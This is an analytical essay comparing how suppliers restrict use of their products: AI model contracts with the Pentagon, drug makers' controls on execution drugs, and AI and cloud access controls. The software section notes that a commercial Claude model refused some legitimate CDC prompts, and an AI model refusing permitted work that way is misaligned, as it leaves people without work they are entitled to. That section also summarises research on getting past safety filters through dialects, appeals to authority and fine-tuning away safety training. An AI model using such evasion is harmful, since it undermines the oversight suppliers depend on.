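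Carson then played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer to see how the new words might fail. The amendment cites FISA, the 1978 law on intelligence wiretaps, which defines surveillance roughly as intercepting communications. The lawyer could argue that analysing purchased records is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" both suggest following someone over time, so a single search might be neither. Carson's example was a search for anyone in Tulsa who had a Samsung phone near 41st Street on 2 March. Carson was unsure whether the Pentagon would really read the clause this way, and noted that most intelligence work depends on good faith.

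OpenAI argues that its terms protect better than Anthropic's did, partly because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published clauses do little to support this. Of the rules they cite, only a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons is cited with the date of a particular version. "The National Security Act of 1947" is the name of a law that Congress has amended many times, and "applicable" laws would normally mean those in force when the question arises. Jain saw nothing in the clauses released by then that would prevent the policies from changing.

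A company that wants its wording to refer to the law as it stands on a given date has to say so, for example by citing each rule "as in force on 27 February 2026, regardless of later amendment". Even that wording would not have prevented the purchases of location data, because the law in force that day already allowed them.

OpenAI's stronger argument is about enforcement. The company runs safety software that can block requests, and it has engineers with security clearances working alongside the military. The district court called Anthropic's limits "purely contractual", because the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used its model. A looser prohibition with working controls may well prevent more harmful use than a strict one that nobody can check.

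But the controls also depend on the contract's wording. *A Tale of Three Contracts* reports that both sides in the Anthropic talks believed a supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses could not legally build its software to refuse lawful requests. The post does not endorse this belief, but if it is correct, OpenAI's software can block only what the contract forbids, and critics' doubts about the clauses apply to the software too. Google's position is weaker still, since it reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

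Critics object that a promise to obey the law adds little to the law itself. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) describes emails in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point to the Pentagon. He noted that US law permits domestic surveillance and wrote that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". A promise tied to law can give the supplier its own right to leave if the customer breaks the law. But it cannot cover uses that the supplier considers harmful and the law allows, which are the uses a refusal to supply is meant to address.

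Relying on the law is also risky for a supplier that misunderstands it. When asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so, but it had in fact been doing so for years.

Fixed limits, however, often use words without a settled legal meaning. "Mass domestic surveillance" is not a standard term in American law. A drafter can avoid this problem by describing the activity itself, for example: "The customer will not use the model to analyse location records of people in the United States obtained without a warrant, whether or not the law permits it." This wording leaves much less to argue about, but it also forbids harmless work, such as checking whether soldiers' phones reveal the position of a base. The company would have to write an exception for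 that work or accept that it is forbidden.

### Who decides, and when exceptions apply

Even when the line is carefully drafted, someone has to decide whether a particular search crosses it. If the supplier decides, the customer has given it a veto. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic denied it, and its head of policy, Sarah Heck, said in a sworn declaration that the company had offered to disclaim any right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Google reportedly accepted a disclaimer with almost the same wording.

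A supplier can rule out a use in advance and still leave the conduct of operations to the customer, but it needs to state which clause prevails if the two conflict. Analysing purchased location data, for example, might be both a lawful operational decision and a forbidden use, and the customer would naturally cite the clause that leaves operations to it.

Authority appears to be split between the Pentagon, which decides what it may ask for, and OpenAI, which decides what its model will refuse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses the technology, while the company says it keeps full discretion over its safety software. The published clauses do not settle what happens when the two disagree about the law.

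Exceptions raise the same difficulty under more time pressure. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in December 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks, asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. The answer outraged Michael, who later declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits.

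Whatever Amodei said, an exception that depends on a phone call is hard to defend to an army. A company should write the exception beforehand and describe the task it covers, such as intercepting an incoming missile. An exception for "defensive" weapons would have started another argument, since Michael had told Amodei that the Pentagon does not distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones.

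### After a breach

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but does not expect that to happen. This right is useful only if OpenAI learns of the breach, and its software and staff give it some chance of finding out. At Google, more than 600 employees objected in an open letter that classified work would keep the company from knowing how the military used its models. Anthropic has faced the same problem. Biddle recounts that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

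Termination is also so drastic that a supplier will hesitate to use it over one improper search, and the customer knows this. A contract can provide smaller steps first, such as a duty to report suspected breaches, a deadline for correcting them, and a right to suspend service only to the unit responsible. None of the terms made public so far includes such steps.

### Signs of a weak line

The easiest weakness to spot is an undefined adjective. A ban on "mass" surveillance leaves open whether searching 5,000 phones counts. A ban on "unconstrained" monitoring is worse, because almost any constraint, even a supervisor's signature, could make the monitoring acceptable. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, warned that the "appropriate human oversight" in Google's terms does not necessarily put a person between identifying a target and ordering fire. The terms also leave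 unclear whether that phrase applies only to weapons or to surveillance too. If it applies to both, surveillance with "appropriate" oversight would be within the intended uses.

The Pentagon repeatedly proposed the qualifier "as appropriate" in its talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. In one draft, it promised to keep the ability to override or disable the AI "as appropriate", which would let the Pentagon decide that this ability wasn't needed. An Anthropic spokesperson complained to Fortune (2026) of "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

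A ban on "intentional" use makes a violation depend on what the customer meant to do rather than what it did. OpenAI's amendment says the Pentagon will not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance. A law firm consulted by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard noted that intent is harder to prove than recklessness or negligence, neither of which the clause covers. Intelligence agencies have also long classed information about Americans that they gather while looking for foreigners as "incidental" collection. In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Leaked documents soon showed that the agency routinely collected such data in vast quantities.

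Some exceptions look like part of the prohibition. OpenAI's clauses bar domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act restricts the use of the armed forces as police, so the clause forbids only what the law already forbids. A single word can have the same effect. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close", and said he had taken the word "unlawful" out of the section on bulk collection. With that word, the section would have banned only unlawful bulk collection. He still wanted to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". The first phrase arguably requires a law authorising the activity, while the second may require only that no law forbids it.

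The last sign is that nobody has the job of deciding whether a use is forbidden. In *Anthropic's line in the sand*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) asks which law "lawful" refers to and who interprets it. A contract can name a person or panel to decide, set a deadline for the ruling and state whether the disputed use stops in the meantime. Otherwise whoever is using the product decides, and on a classified network that may be an officer whose searches the supplier never sees.

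## Controlling a physical product: execution drugs

Drug makers objected to the use of their products in executions before they could prevent it. Hospira, then the only American supplier of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, issued a statement on the subject in March 2010, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Statements from drug manufacturers and medical professionals*. Marris reports in *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* that the company regularly told every state that it disapproved. The states kept using the drug. A manufacturer sells mainly to wholesalers, who sell to pharmacies and hospitals, so it usually has no contract with a prison and may not know that the prison has its product.

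### From objecting to controlling

At the time, most states executed prisoners with three drugs in sequence: thiopental to make the prisoner unconscious, pancuronium bromide to paralyse the body, and potassium chloride to stop the heart. Hospira had suspended production of thiopental in the summer of 2009, when its supplier stopped making the active ingredient. It planned to restart production at a plant near Milan, but the Italian government demanded an assurance that nobody would use the drug in an execution. Hospira could not give that assurance because it could not control who bought its products. On 21 January 2011 it abandoned the drug, saying that it would not expose its employees or factories to liability in Italy.

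Ending production keeps a drug out of prisons more surely than any contract. Stopping thiopental production cost Hospira little, because the drug brought in less than a quarter of one percent of its sales. Hospitals lost the drug too, but by then they had mostly moved to newer anaesthetics. A company whose product had no good replacement could hardly have done the same.

Lundbeck, a Danish company, faced that problem within days. Oklahoma had switched from thiopental to pentobarbital, which some patients need for emergency seizures. Only Lundbeck made pentobarbital in the United States. The company learned from reporters that its drug had almost certainly helped to kill three prisoners. It wrote to Oklahoma to object, but its spokeswoman told Marris that "from a legal perspective, we can't control that".

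She was right that a letter could not bind Oklahoma, but Lundbeck could still choose its own customers. In June 2011 more than 60 doctors published an open letter to its chief executive in *The Lancet*, and Georgia used pentobarbital to execute Roy Blankenship despite the company's warnings. On 1 July Lundbeck announced that it would restrict distribution, and it then sold the drug only to buyers it had vetted. It needed no new legal powers to do this. In The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs*, Lundbeck's communications director recalled that rebuilding the distribution system took five months, and that the hard part was keeping the drug available to the few patients who needed it.

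Reprieve, a human rights group based in London, advised Lundbeck and later about two dozen other companies. Fresenius Kabi, a German-owned manufacturer, announced in September 2012 that it would keep its propofol, a common hospital anaesthetic, out of executions. When Pfizer announced its policy in May 2016, BioSpace's *Pfizer Joins 24 Other Companies in Blocking Use of 7 Drugs* put the number of companies with such policies at 25. Pfizer could adapt the kind of system that Lundbeck had to invent. Maya Foa of Reprieve told The Intercept that working with Pfizer had been much easier than working with Lundbeck because the terrain was by then "much more mapped out".

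The total of 25 probably overstates how many companies had working controls. Some statements on the Death Penalty Information Center's list announce restrictions on distribution, but others only express opposition. Companies that have only objected are roughly where Lundbeck was in January 2011.

### How restricted distribution works

Restricted distribution means selling only through chosen distributors who promise not to resell to specified kinds of buyers. According to Reprieve's *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill*, manufacturers can adapt the system to each drug's patients and existing sales channels. Connecticut Public's *Pfizer To Stop Selling Drugs For Use In Lethal Injections* quotes the terms of Pfizer's version at length.

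The company first lists the products it will restrict. Pfizer listed seven: the paralytics pancuronium, rocuronium and vecuronium bromide, the sedative midazolam, the anaesthetic propofol, the opioid hydromorphone, and potassium chloride. Such a list goes out of date when states change their methods. Lundbeck would have had no reason to restrict pentobarbital in 2009, and no state used midazolam in an execution until Florida did in October 2013. Someone at the company therefore has to check the states' execution protocols regularly and add any new drugs to the list.

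Next it chooses the wholesalers, distributors and direct purchasers who may buy the listed products. A short list is easier to supervise, but each company on it needs a signed contract containing the restriction. Alvogen, a maker of generic drugs, began selling midazolam in August 2017, almost four years after states started using the drug in executions. According to the Nevada Attorney General's *Petition to Dissolve Stay of Execution Under NRS 176.492* (2018), Alvogen and its distributor Cardinal Health did not formally agree to restrict sales until 28 May 2018. Before that, one of Alvogen's vice presidents had only been under the "impression" that Cardinal was not selling the drug to prisons. A new promise also may not cover stock already in a distributor's warehouse unless the contract says so.

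Pfizer's distributors promise not to resell the seven drugs to correctional institutions "for use in lethal injections". This wording lets prisons keep buying medicine for sick inmates, but it requires distributors to work out why a regular customer wants a drug. McKesson, the distributor that sold Pfizer's vecuronium to Arkansas, had supplied the state's prisons for years. Fresenius Kabi's contracts barred all sales to corrections departments, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Drugmaker Sues Nebraska as 15 Death Penalty States Oppose Ruling* (2018), so distributors only had to recognise the customer. This simpler rule may inconvenience prison doctors. It probably matters little for a paralytic used in surgery, since prisoners who need an operation can go to a hospital, but it matters more for a sedative that an infirmary might need in an emergency.

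Government buyers must also sign a certificate stating that they will use Pfizer's drugs only for "medically prescribed patient care and not for any penal purposes" and will not pass them to anyone else. An official who wants the drugs for an execution then has to lie in writing, which many officials will be reluctant to do.

A private intermediary can still get around the certificate. In 2011 a spokesman for Oklahoma's prisons said the state got pentobarbital from an anonymous private pharmacist, without a prescription and apparently for cash. In Louisiana in 2014, a local hospital sent prison officials 20 vials of hydromorphone without knowing what they were for. An official there later said the hospital would never have sent them had it known. Pfizer's published terms do not mention private pharmacies or hospitals that buy through a wholesaler. A manufacturer can close this gap by requiring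 its distributors to get the same promise from every buyer of a listed drug.

Once the promises are in place, the company has to check orders. Pfizer said that it would "consistently monitor" distribution of the seven products and act on any breach, Business Standard reported. Sales totals are not much help because an execution uses so little of a drug; McKesson's dispute with Arkansas concerned ten vials. More useful signs are a prison ordering a surgical drug it has never bought before, an order soon after a state changes its protocol, or an odd delivery address. Alvogen complained that Nevada had its midazolam shipped to an office more than 200 miles from the prison with the execution chamber, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2018). The state replied that it had ordered from its usual medical supplier. A distributor can avoid this argument by programming its ordering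 system to block listed drugs for any corrections account until a pharmacist has asked what they are for.

If a prison obtains a vial anyway, the company can offer a refund and ask for it back. Alvogen had written to states before the sale, asking them to return any of its products they held. McKesson refunded Arkansas in full, but the state kept the drug. A prison that has spent months looking for a drug has no reason to return it unless someone can impose consequences for keeping it.

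### Export controls and Missouri's propofol

European governments had more leverage. Most of them oppose capital punishment, and they could ban exports even if manufacturers or wholesalers wanted to sell. When Hospira's thiopental ran short, California and Arizona bought supplies from Dream Pharma, a wholesaler in west London. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed such imports, saying that it deferred to law enforcement on execution drugs. On 30 November 2010, the British government banned exports of thiopental to the United States. A spokesperson told Marris that Britain was trading the drug only for executions, so the ban did not cost legitimate exporters any business.

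Britain at first hesitated to control the other two drugs in the standard sequence, which had ordinary medical uses. In April 2011 it put controls on both, as well as on pentobarbital.

In December 2011 the European Commission added short- and intermediate-acting barbiturate anaesthetics, a class that includes thiopental and pentobarbital, to a 2005 EU regulation on trade in goods that could be used for torture or capital punishment. Since then exporters have needed official authorisation to send these drugs to a country that might use them in executions. The rule applies equally to unscrupulous wholesalers, which no manufacturer's contract can achieve. But it covers only exports, so it would not have helped Lundbeck, whose pentobarbital and its active ingredient both came from the United States.

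The 2011 change did not cover propofol, which is not a barbiturate, and Missouri planned to use it in executions. A wholesaler had mistakenly sold the state some of Fresenius Kabi's propofol, in breach of the manufacturer's restrictions, and spent months asking for it back. The EU was considering adding propofol to its list if an American state used it to kill a prisoner. Most of the propofol in American hospitals came from Europe, so a permit requirement could have delayed supplies for millions of operations.

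That risk gave doctors a reason to object, whatever they thought of the death penalty. In September 2013, the Missouri Society of Anesthesiologists issued a statement on the use of propofol in executions. In October, the state returned the vials and Governor Jay Nixon called off an execution planned with the drug. Missouri soon resumed executions with a different drug, but it had given up propofol because keeping a few vials endangered the supply to every hospital in the state.

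The threat worked only because carrying it out would have hurt patients. It also put pressure on Fresenius Kabi, which stood to lose much of its American propofol business if its own controls failed. The company was still worried about this five years later. When it sued Nebraska, it listed closer scrutiny by EU regulators among the harms it feared, Courthouse News Service reported.

### Three lawsuits

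In 2017 and 2018, three companies went to court to stop a state from using drugs it had already obtained for executions. Each asked for an interim order, a temporary ban that a judge can impose before trial, because the prisoner would otherwise be executed before the case was heard.

| | Arkansas, 2017 | Nevada, 2018 | Nebraska, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued | McKesson, a distributor | Alvogen, a manufacturer | Fresenius Kabi, a manufacturer |
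| Did it sell to the prison itself? | Yes | No | No |
| Interim ruling | Use barred, but the state supreme court suspended the order a day later | Use barred from July 2018 to October 2019 | Order refused, and refused again on appeal |
| What happened to the execution | Four executions that April | Never took place | Took place on schedule |
| How the case ended | Dismissed in April 2018, after the drug expired | Dropped in 2020, with expired drugs returned for refunds | Dropped in August 2018 |

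McKesson had the most direct claim because it had dealt with the prison department itself. It sought rescission, which cancels a sale and restores what each side gave, arguing that Arkansas had misused a medical licence and that the sale was a mistake. YubaNet reports that it also asked for replevin, a court order to return wrongly held property. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices clear stops on lethal drug* notes that McKesson's contract with the manufacturer had barred the sale.

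There was good evidence of concealment. Rory Griffin, a deputy director of the prison department, admitted in court that he had deliberately avoided a paper trail when he ordered the vecuronium. FindLaw reported that Griffin had not kept his text messages with the McKesson salesman, but that the salesman had kept them and testified that Griffin never said the drug was for executions. The state's lawyers argued that Arkansas was immune from the suit and that McKesson had "made a mistake but cannot unwind the transaction", the Press Herald reported.

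McKesson's daily statements (2017) show how little time the company had. It won a court order on 14 April 2017 and gave it up the next day, when a separate ruling halted the executions for other reasons. It sued again on 18 April and won a second order on the 19th. The Arkansas Supreme Court suspended that order on the 20th, and the state executed four men before the end of the month.

The trial court later refused to dismiss the lawsuit, and the state appealed. But the remaining vecuronium expired on 1 March 2018, and Associated Press' *Arkansas, company seek to dismiss case over execution drug* (2018) reports that both sides then asked the state supreme court to end the case. The court did so on 26 April. Womack's concurring opinion (2018) in *State of Arkansas v. McKesson Medical-Surgical, Inc* criticises the trial judge for not ruling on which county should hear the case, but does not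 consider whether McKesson was entitled to its drug, so the case leaves the strongest kind of claim untested.

Nevada's prison department ordered midazolam from Cardinal Health on 9 and 10 May 2018 for the execution of Scott Dozier, who had given up his appeals and asked to die. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, sued for the records, and a judge made the state reveal who had manufactured its drugs. That disclosure led Alvogen to sue Nevada on 10 July, the day before the scheduled execution. Alvogen claimed that the state had got the midazolam by subterfuge and that the drug still belonged to the company.

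The next morning, Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez barred the state from using the drug. She relied on a letter that Alvogen had sent in April opposing its use in executions, according to PBS's *Nevada judge halts execution after objections from drug company*. Nevada's protocol required three drugs, and the state could no longer use one of them, so a second judge had to postpone the execution.

In September, after a week of hearings, Gonzalez issued a longer injunction. She found that the prison department was not a good faith purchaser because its officials knew of Alvogen's objection when they bought the drug (Death Penalty Information Center, 2018). The department's pharmacy director had reacted to the objection with "Oh shit" and asked whether to order more, because she expected to be cut off once the press found out.

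Sandoz and Hikma, two other manufacturers that had joined the case, lost. Both had also prohibited the use of their drugs in executions, and Gonzalez said that she was "disturbed" by how the state had acquired the drugs. But there was no evidence that either company had sales controls in place with Cardinal Health when Nevada bought its drugs. Gonzalez found that Alvogen did have such controls, and that its contract with Cardinal barred these sales. The state disputed this, pointing out that the formal restriction dated from 28 May, after its first two orders. Alvogen said that Nevada had placed another order on 29 May. If the state was right about the dates, Alvogen's written contract covered only that last order.

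The injunction lasted long enough to keep Nevada from using the drugs. After Dozier killed himself in prison in 2019, the Nevada Supreme Court's *Order Dismissing Appeals* (2019) cancelled the injunction as moot, because no execution was scheduled and the midazolam would expire by the end of January 2020. The court did not decide whether a manufacturer could sue. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Battle over drugs for Nevada execution ends with no decision* reports that the companies eventually took back their expired products and refunded the state. Each side paid its own legal costs, and Nevada was left without the drugs for an execution.

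Fresenius Kabi sued Nebraska four weeks after Alvogen's first success, and a week before the state was due to execute Carey Dean Moore. It said Nebraska must have obtained the company's potassium chloride and cisatracurium, a paralytic, in breach of the company's contracts with distributors. But Nebraska refused to identify its supplier. Fresenius Kabi had to infer from details such as vial size that the drugs were its own, and its lawyer told the court, "If they're not our drugs, tell us." The Nebraska Attorney General (2018) said only that the state had bought its drugs lawfully.

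Judge Richard Kopf refused to stop the execution. He held that the company could not show it would be harmed without proving the drugs were its own. He also gave great weight to the wishes of the voters, who had recently restored the death penalty after the legislature abolished it, and of Moore, who wanted the sentence carried out. Three days later, the Eighth Circuit rejected the company's appeal in *Fresenius Kabi USA, LLC v. State of Nebraska* (2018), finding the alleged injury "too speculative", which was enough by itself to defeat the request. Nebraska executed Moore the next day, and Awesome Capital's *Drug firms drop lawsuit to keep Neb. from using their products* (2018) reports that Fresenius Kabi dropped its lawsuit two weeks later.

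Some obvious explanations for the different results in Nevada and Nebraska do not work. Both prisoners wanted to die. Fresenius Kabi also gave its court more time than Alvogen did, and its contracts, as it described them, were at least as strict. The clearest factual difference is that Nevada had been forced to name the manufacturers and Nebraska had not. (State secrecy laws, discussed later, make the position in Nebraska the more common one.)

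The judges also saw the harm differently. Gonzalez accepted that the companies would lose sales, investors and recruits if an execution went ahead, whereas Kopf saw mainly "corporate self-interest" set against a democratic vote. The appeal court considered only whether Kopf had abused his discretion, so its ruling does not require another judge to refuse a better-documented request.

The interim order decided the practical result in each case because the drugs were about to expire. Nebraska's potassium chloride was due to expire on 31 August 2018, and Kelly (2018) reports in *Federal lethal injection lawsuit becomes a showdown over future Nebraska executions* that the head of the state's prisons said he had no other supplier. A three-week delay could have made the drug unusable without any ruling on who owned it. A company in this position needs an interim order quickly and may never have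 to win a trial.

### Why the maker's claim is weak, and how to strengthen it

A manufacturer can contract with a distributor not to sell its drugs to prisons. If the distributor does so anyway, the manufacturer can sue it for damages, but the prison has made no promise to the manufacturer. American courts have generally refused to enforce restrictions on ordinary goods against later buyers, although restrictions on the use of land can bind later owners.

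Nevada's lawyers relied on *Garst v. Hall & Lyon*, a 1901 Massachusetts case about the medicine Phenyo-Caffein. The maker had its buyers promise not to resell below a fixed price. A company further down the supply chain knew about the promise but bought large quantities and planned to undercut that price. The court held that the promise bound only those who had made it. On this reasoning, Alvogen's April letter did not bind Nevada, because knowing about somebody else's contract does not make a buyer party to it.

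Gonzalez's finding of bad faith does not fully answer this argument. Under general American sales law, a buyer's good faith matters most when the seller's own title is defective. Someone who obtains goods by fraud gets a voidable title, which the victim can cancel, but an honest later buyer can keep the goods. Nevada argued in its brief that Cardinal had bought the midazolam from Alvogen honestly and owned it outright, so Cardinal could pass full ownership to the state whatever the state knew. Gonzalez was not persuaded, but no higher court endorsed her view, and another manufacturer would be unwise to depend on it.

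The same rule helps the distributor. If a prison deceives a distributor into selling a drug, the distributor is the victim of the fraud and can try to cancel the sale, as McKesson did. Even Nevada's lawyers conceded that McKesson had a "more plausible" claim than Alvogen because it had dealt directly with the state. A manufacturer's contract can therefore require the distributor to demand the return of a diverted drug and either sue for it or transfer its claim to the manufacturer. The contract should also require the distributor to keep all order records, including text messages, which were the best evidence in Arkansas.

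A promise from the prison itself would be stronger still. Pfizer's certificate for government buyers comes close to this. A manufacturer could add terms in which the buyer makes the promise to the manufacturer as well as the distributor, agrees to return the product on request, and accepts that the manufacturer may enforce the terms. The manufacturer would then have its own legal claim if the certificate was false. The state might still plead immunity, as Arkansas did, and the certificate wouldn't bind a prison that bought through a pharmacist and so never signed it.

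A manufacturer can't easily keep ownership of a drug it sells. If the contract says the manufacturer retains title, sales law generally reduces that clause to a security interest, the kind of claim on goods that a lender takes to secure a debt. In its brief, Nevada quotes two legal scholars who consider security interests a firmer basis for control than a promise attached to goods. Nevada also argues that using a security interest to obstruct executions would be void as against public policy, and a court in a state with the death penalty might well agree.

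A genuine consignment, in which the distributor holds the stock but the manufacturer still owns it, is more promising. A buyer who knows that a sale violates the owner's rights is generally not protected, so warning letters like Alvogen's would carry legal weight. But the manufacturer would have to rewrite its terms with distributors and bear the cost of unsold stock, and few companies will do that for a product that earns them almost nothing from prisons.

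Fresenius Kabi's defeat suggests two cheaper ways for a manufacturer to prepare. It can have its distributors record which customer received each numbered batch, so that it can trace a sale to a prison even if the state refuses to name its source. It can also collect evidence of likely harm before any execution is scheduled, such as statements from hospital customers and investors about what they would do if a prison used the drug. Fresenius Kabi had one week between filing its lawsuit and the execution, too little time to start gathering either the records or the evidence.

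## Controlling access to software and AI models

A drug maker has to rely on other firms to enforce its refusal because it gives up control of the drug at the first sale. A company that supplies an AI model may never have to hand over the product. A model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, that must be run on a computer. Whoever operates the computer can read the requests, filter them and shut the model off. A supplier that operates the computer can therefore enforce a use restriction directly. If the customer operates it, the supplier is in about the same position as Hospira in 2010, able to object to uses but not to see or stop them.

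### Four ways to deliver a model

A supplier can run an AI model on its own servers, offer it through another company's cloud, install it on a network the customer controls, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The supplier's control usually shrinks in that order.

| Delivery | What the supplier can see | What it can block | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own servers | Requests and answers, unless it has promised not to look | Single requests and whole accounts | The service, at once |
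| A partner's cloud | What the partner agrees to pass on | What the partner agrees to filter | Access, usually with the partner's help |
| A customer's classified network | Nothing, unless the contract gives it a role there | Only what it trained the model to refuse | Future versions |
| Downloadable weights | What users publish or others report | Only what it trained the model to refuse, until a user removes that training | Future versions |

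A developer can block certain requests in two ways. It can train the model itself to refuse them, in which case anyone who copies the weights also copies the refusals. Or it can add a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers for forbidden content but works only where someone has installed it.

Safety filters and safety training are not reliable, even on the supplier's own servers. In 2024 Klyman collected research showing that users could get past filters by writing in uncommon dialects or appealing to authority. Customers could also undo a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples) through the developer's own service. Klyman concluded that even developers who kept their weights private probably could not enforce their policies in many cases. Filters have changed since then, so the research is better evidence that these methods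 can fail than of how well today's products work.

Selling through a partner's cloud adds another difficulty, because the partner carries models from several developers with different rules. Amazon's cloud offered models from seven developers in April 2024. Klyman compared their policies across 127 kinds of forbidden use and found that Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of them. Amazon would have had to build a separate filter for each policy or apply the strictest rule to every model. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies had built such filters. A supplier that sells through a partner should therefore settle in the contract who reads the alerts and who can close an account.

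### Claude Gov

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, since March 2025. In an August 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how little control Anthropic has over the military's use of the model.

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and makes users accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the safeguard layer is only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot stop anything, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. Because of these gaps, the court called Anthropic's two bans purely contractual.

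Anthropic also cannot shut down a deployed model or patch it like ordinary software. The model stays fixed, so to change anything the company has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before they approve it for use. Anthropic's only technical leverage is to withhold the next version. This is a slow way to withdraw, although a customer that wants the best available model will soon notice the loss.

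Most of these details come from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had a motive to stress its lack of control, since the government was claiming it could sabotage military systems. But the government had just as strong a motive to show that Anthropic had access, and it offered no evidence that it did.

Anthropic gave up commercial safeguards that could block a government user, though the only one they are known to have blocked, a civilian agency, was doing legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous pathogens look the same whoever asks them. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

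### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI says it kept the controls that Anthropic lacked. It places cleared staff alongside the military, delivers the model only through the cloud, and runs a "safety stack", its term for the classifiers and other software around the model. The company says it can update the classifiers and "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says it will not supply versions without safety training.

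If this works as described, OpenAI has roughly as much control as a company running its own servers, even though its customer is the Pentagon, which Anthropic could not observe. A supplier can keep control even when the customer's work is secret, but it has to negotiate for a place inside the network.

Cloud deployment does less to prevent autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an "edge device", meaning a computer in the weapon. A drone that must keep working after it loses its radio link does need a model on board. But a weapon with a working connection could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre, and only the classifiers, the staff and the contract could then prevent this use.

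Outsiders can confirm only parts of this arrangement. The contract document dated 27 February that Biddle obtained provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations. But their stated job is to help government employees install and use the system, which is different from watching for misuse, and someone who does both may be reluctant to report the people they work beside. Because the "System Oversight" section is redacted, outsiders can tell only that the two sides agreed on something under that name.

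Biddle found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI. This is only weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

Outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI's classifiers look for, how often they block a request, or what happens when the Pentagon objects. Parts of the system may not have existed when OpenAI announced it. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 March that the company would enforce its red lines partly through technical systems it "plans to build". The Intercept noted that OpenAI had not explained how its experts could oversee an organisation with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said only publishing the contract would settle the doubts.

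Even the contract might not settle how readily the model refuses requests. The disputed document containing the request for "minimal refusal rates" is numbered P00003. The Intercept also obtained a paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicating that OpenAI accepted an expanded version numbered P00003 that day. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. OpenAI's denial could still be true if two texts had the same number, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

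OpenAI could make its claims easier to test without revealing any operations. It could publish how many requests its classifiers blocked in each category, or let an independent auditor with a security clearance report whether the controls are running.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Running the servers is not enough to control how they are used if the supplier has promised not to look at what is on them. Microsoft's standard terms, which applied to the Israeli defence ministry, prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, nevertheless used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carries The Guardian's report, put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes,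 held in a data centre in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit recalled an internal slogan, "A million calls an hour". Intelligence officers could play back and analyse the calls of an entire population.

Microsoft had already looked into its work for the ministry and missed this. In May 2025, it announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms (Microsoft, 2025). It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on a government cloud that other companies supported. But the phone calls were on Microsoft's own servers, not in either of those places.

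The Guardian exposed the archive on 6 August in a joint investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. It reported that the project had followed a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander, and that Microsoft had worked with the unit on moving intelligence material into Azure. So some Microsoft employees knew about the project, whether or not they knew what the files contained.

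Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the investigators never opened the ministry's files, because the company does not access customers' content in such inquiries. They instead examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found that the ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. This supported parts of The Guardian's account. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments.

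At least some of those business records presumably existed during the first review. By the second review, journalists had told the investigators which unit, which country and what kind of data to look for. Billing records show how much data a customer stores but not what the data is, so someone reading them could hardly tell thousands of terabytes of phone calls from the same amount of satellite images. A supplier that will not read its customers' files can still check for unusually large orders from intelligence agencies and ask what they are for.

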